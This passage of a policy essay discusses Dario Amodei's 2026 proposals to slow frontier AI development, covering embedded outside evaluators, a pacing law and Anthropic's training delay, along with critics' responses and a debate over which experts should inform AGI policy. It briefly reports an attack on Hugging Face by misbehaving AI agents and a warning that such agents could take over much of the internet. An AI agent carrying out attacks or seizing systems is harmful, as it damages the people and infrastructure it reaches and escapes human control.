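In September, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly behaved agents might do once they were more capable. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

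Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. Musk supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

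Governments were less receptive. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. The Chinese complaint had some basis, since the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The voluntary White House accord that technology executives signed in late September also included steps similar to Amodei's use of outside evaluators.

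On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that it would apply only to companies developing the most advanced AI and would require:

- risk assessments when a company begins to train a new model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- outside tests, after which regulators could block a dangerous model;
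- evaluators embedded in every such company;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors;
- safety standards that rise with a model's abilities.

Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its behaviour, and would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Diario TI, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

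Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next generation. If a company finished such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 8 per cent, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require by at most 33 to 49 per cent. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

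### Whether the calls refute the argument

Fisher and Severini write that competitive pressure encourages companies and states to "stop at nothing" to build AGI. In 2026, however, two of the leading companies paused some of their work for weeks at a time, partly because they believed in transformation. A company that expected AI to remain an ordinary technology would have had less reason to worry about automated research. Many people in the industry believe both that AGI would make its builder rich, which encourages a race, and that its builder might lose control of it, which encourages caution.

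The people who signed the letter or proposed a speed limit also reject one premise of strong transformationalism, that nothing can stop the process. Amodei insists that the risks depend on people's choices, and compares the opposite view to rolling "cosmic dice". But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Vinge gave much the same reason for thinking a ban would fail.

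Competition probably limited these delays, even if it did not prevent them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on a site hostile to the proposal, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. The same report says that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, one company's restraint did not slow its rival, as the two-company model would predict.

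Critics disagree about whether the proposals go too far or not far enough. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. On the other side, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by trying to lead, even if it does so to set an example on safety. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz also says the evaluators have not received the full access companies promised.

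The stock market offered some support for the AI Now Institute's view that warnings about AI also advertise it. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that shares in Anthropic, by then publicly traded, rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the November essay. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, which Mynavi News links to a passage about how Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own. A few hours of trading prove little, but investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for slowing down, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice. Still, a purely self-interested company would have had little reason to ask for regulators with the power to block its products.

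### If the skeptics are wrong

Fisher and Severini focus on the danger of believing in AGI too readily. But if the skeptics are wrong, a society that listened to them could face powerful AI without the laws, inspectors or security it needs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he warned that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess by someone with a stake in the matter, but even a much longer warning might not be enough. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the July letter, argued that nobody can reliably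 build the necessary defences in the middle of a crisis.

Preparing for AGI could make it more likely, for example by persuading investors that it is close, but preparing can still be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AGI that would do $100 billion of damage to an unprepared society, and that preparing would halve the damage but raise the chance to 15 per cent. The expected damage would still fall from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. Leaving aside its own cost, preparation would be worthwhile unless it at least doubled the chance of AGI.

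The kind of preparation matters more than the amount. Outside evaluators and rules for reporting incidents give companies little reason to race, but a national programme to build AGI before China does would make the race worse. The AI Now Institute accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of the second approach, with government acting as the industry's "chief enabler". A government worried about a self-fulfilling prophecy can therefore take AGI seriously without trying to build it first.

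### Whose expertise counts

Fisher and Severini urge governments to consult philosophers and political theorists as well as computer scientists, but they leave out historians of technology, who would be an obvious addition. To show how far apart different groups are, they quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress in 2024 that people outside the industry often treated AGI as a fantasy or "a marketing ploy", while its engineers pursued it "as an entirely serious goal".

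Toner's testimony is good evidence that the engineers mean to build AGI, but it does not show that they can. It could support wider consultation, because outsiders might correct the engineers' assumptions about history and might also learn that the companies are serious. Salvaggio thinks this kind of correction is rare in AI policy, because people who doubt AGI feel they have to apologise for being skeptical before anyone will listen.

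Technical experts can also make mistakes in subjects that other people know better. The AI Now Institute cites a claim in *Nature* that an automated laboratory guided by AI had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the analysis. For the same reason, the institute wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, which extends the idea of expertise well beyond the academic subjects on Fisher and Severini's list.

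The main objection is that no discipline has a proven record of predicting technology decades ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about twenty years, and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules did better than most of them. The experts' fields made little difference, and most of his questions covered only a few years. The debate over AI already includes people from the humanities, whose record is no more reassuring. The historian Henry Adams, for example, calculated that thought might reach its limit in 1921. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the poor quality of the debate, so they do not claim that scholars have earned more authority.

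The objection is strong if governments want these scholars to give a date for AGI, but the scholars can help in other ways. A philosopher can show that a forecast depends on an unstated definition, and a historian can explain why earlier safety rules failed. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block models that cross certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he suggests no levels and leaves a qualified agency to set them. Computer scientists can measure what a model does, and political theorists have studied for centuries how much risk the public should accept and who has the right to accept it on the public's behalf. A regulator would have to answer those two questions even if it knew exactly when AGI would arrive.
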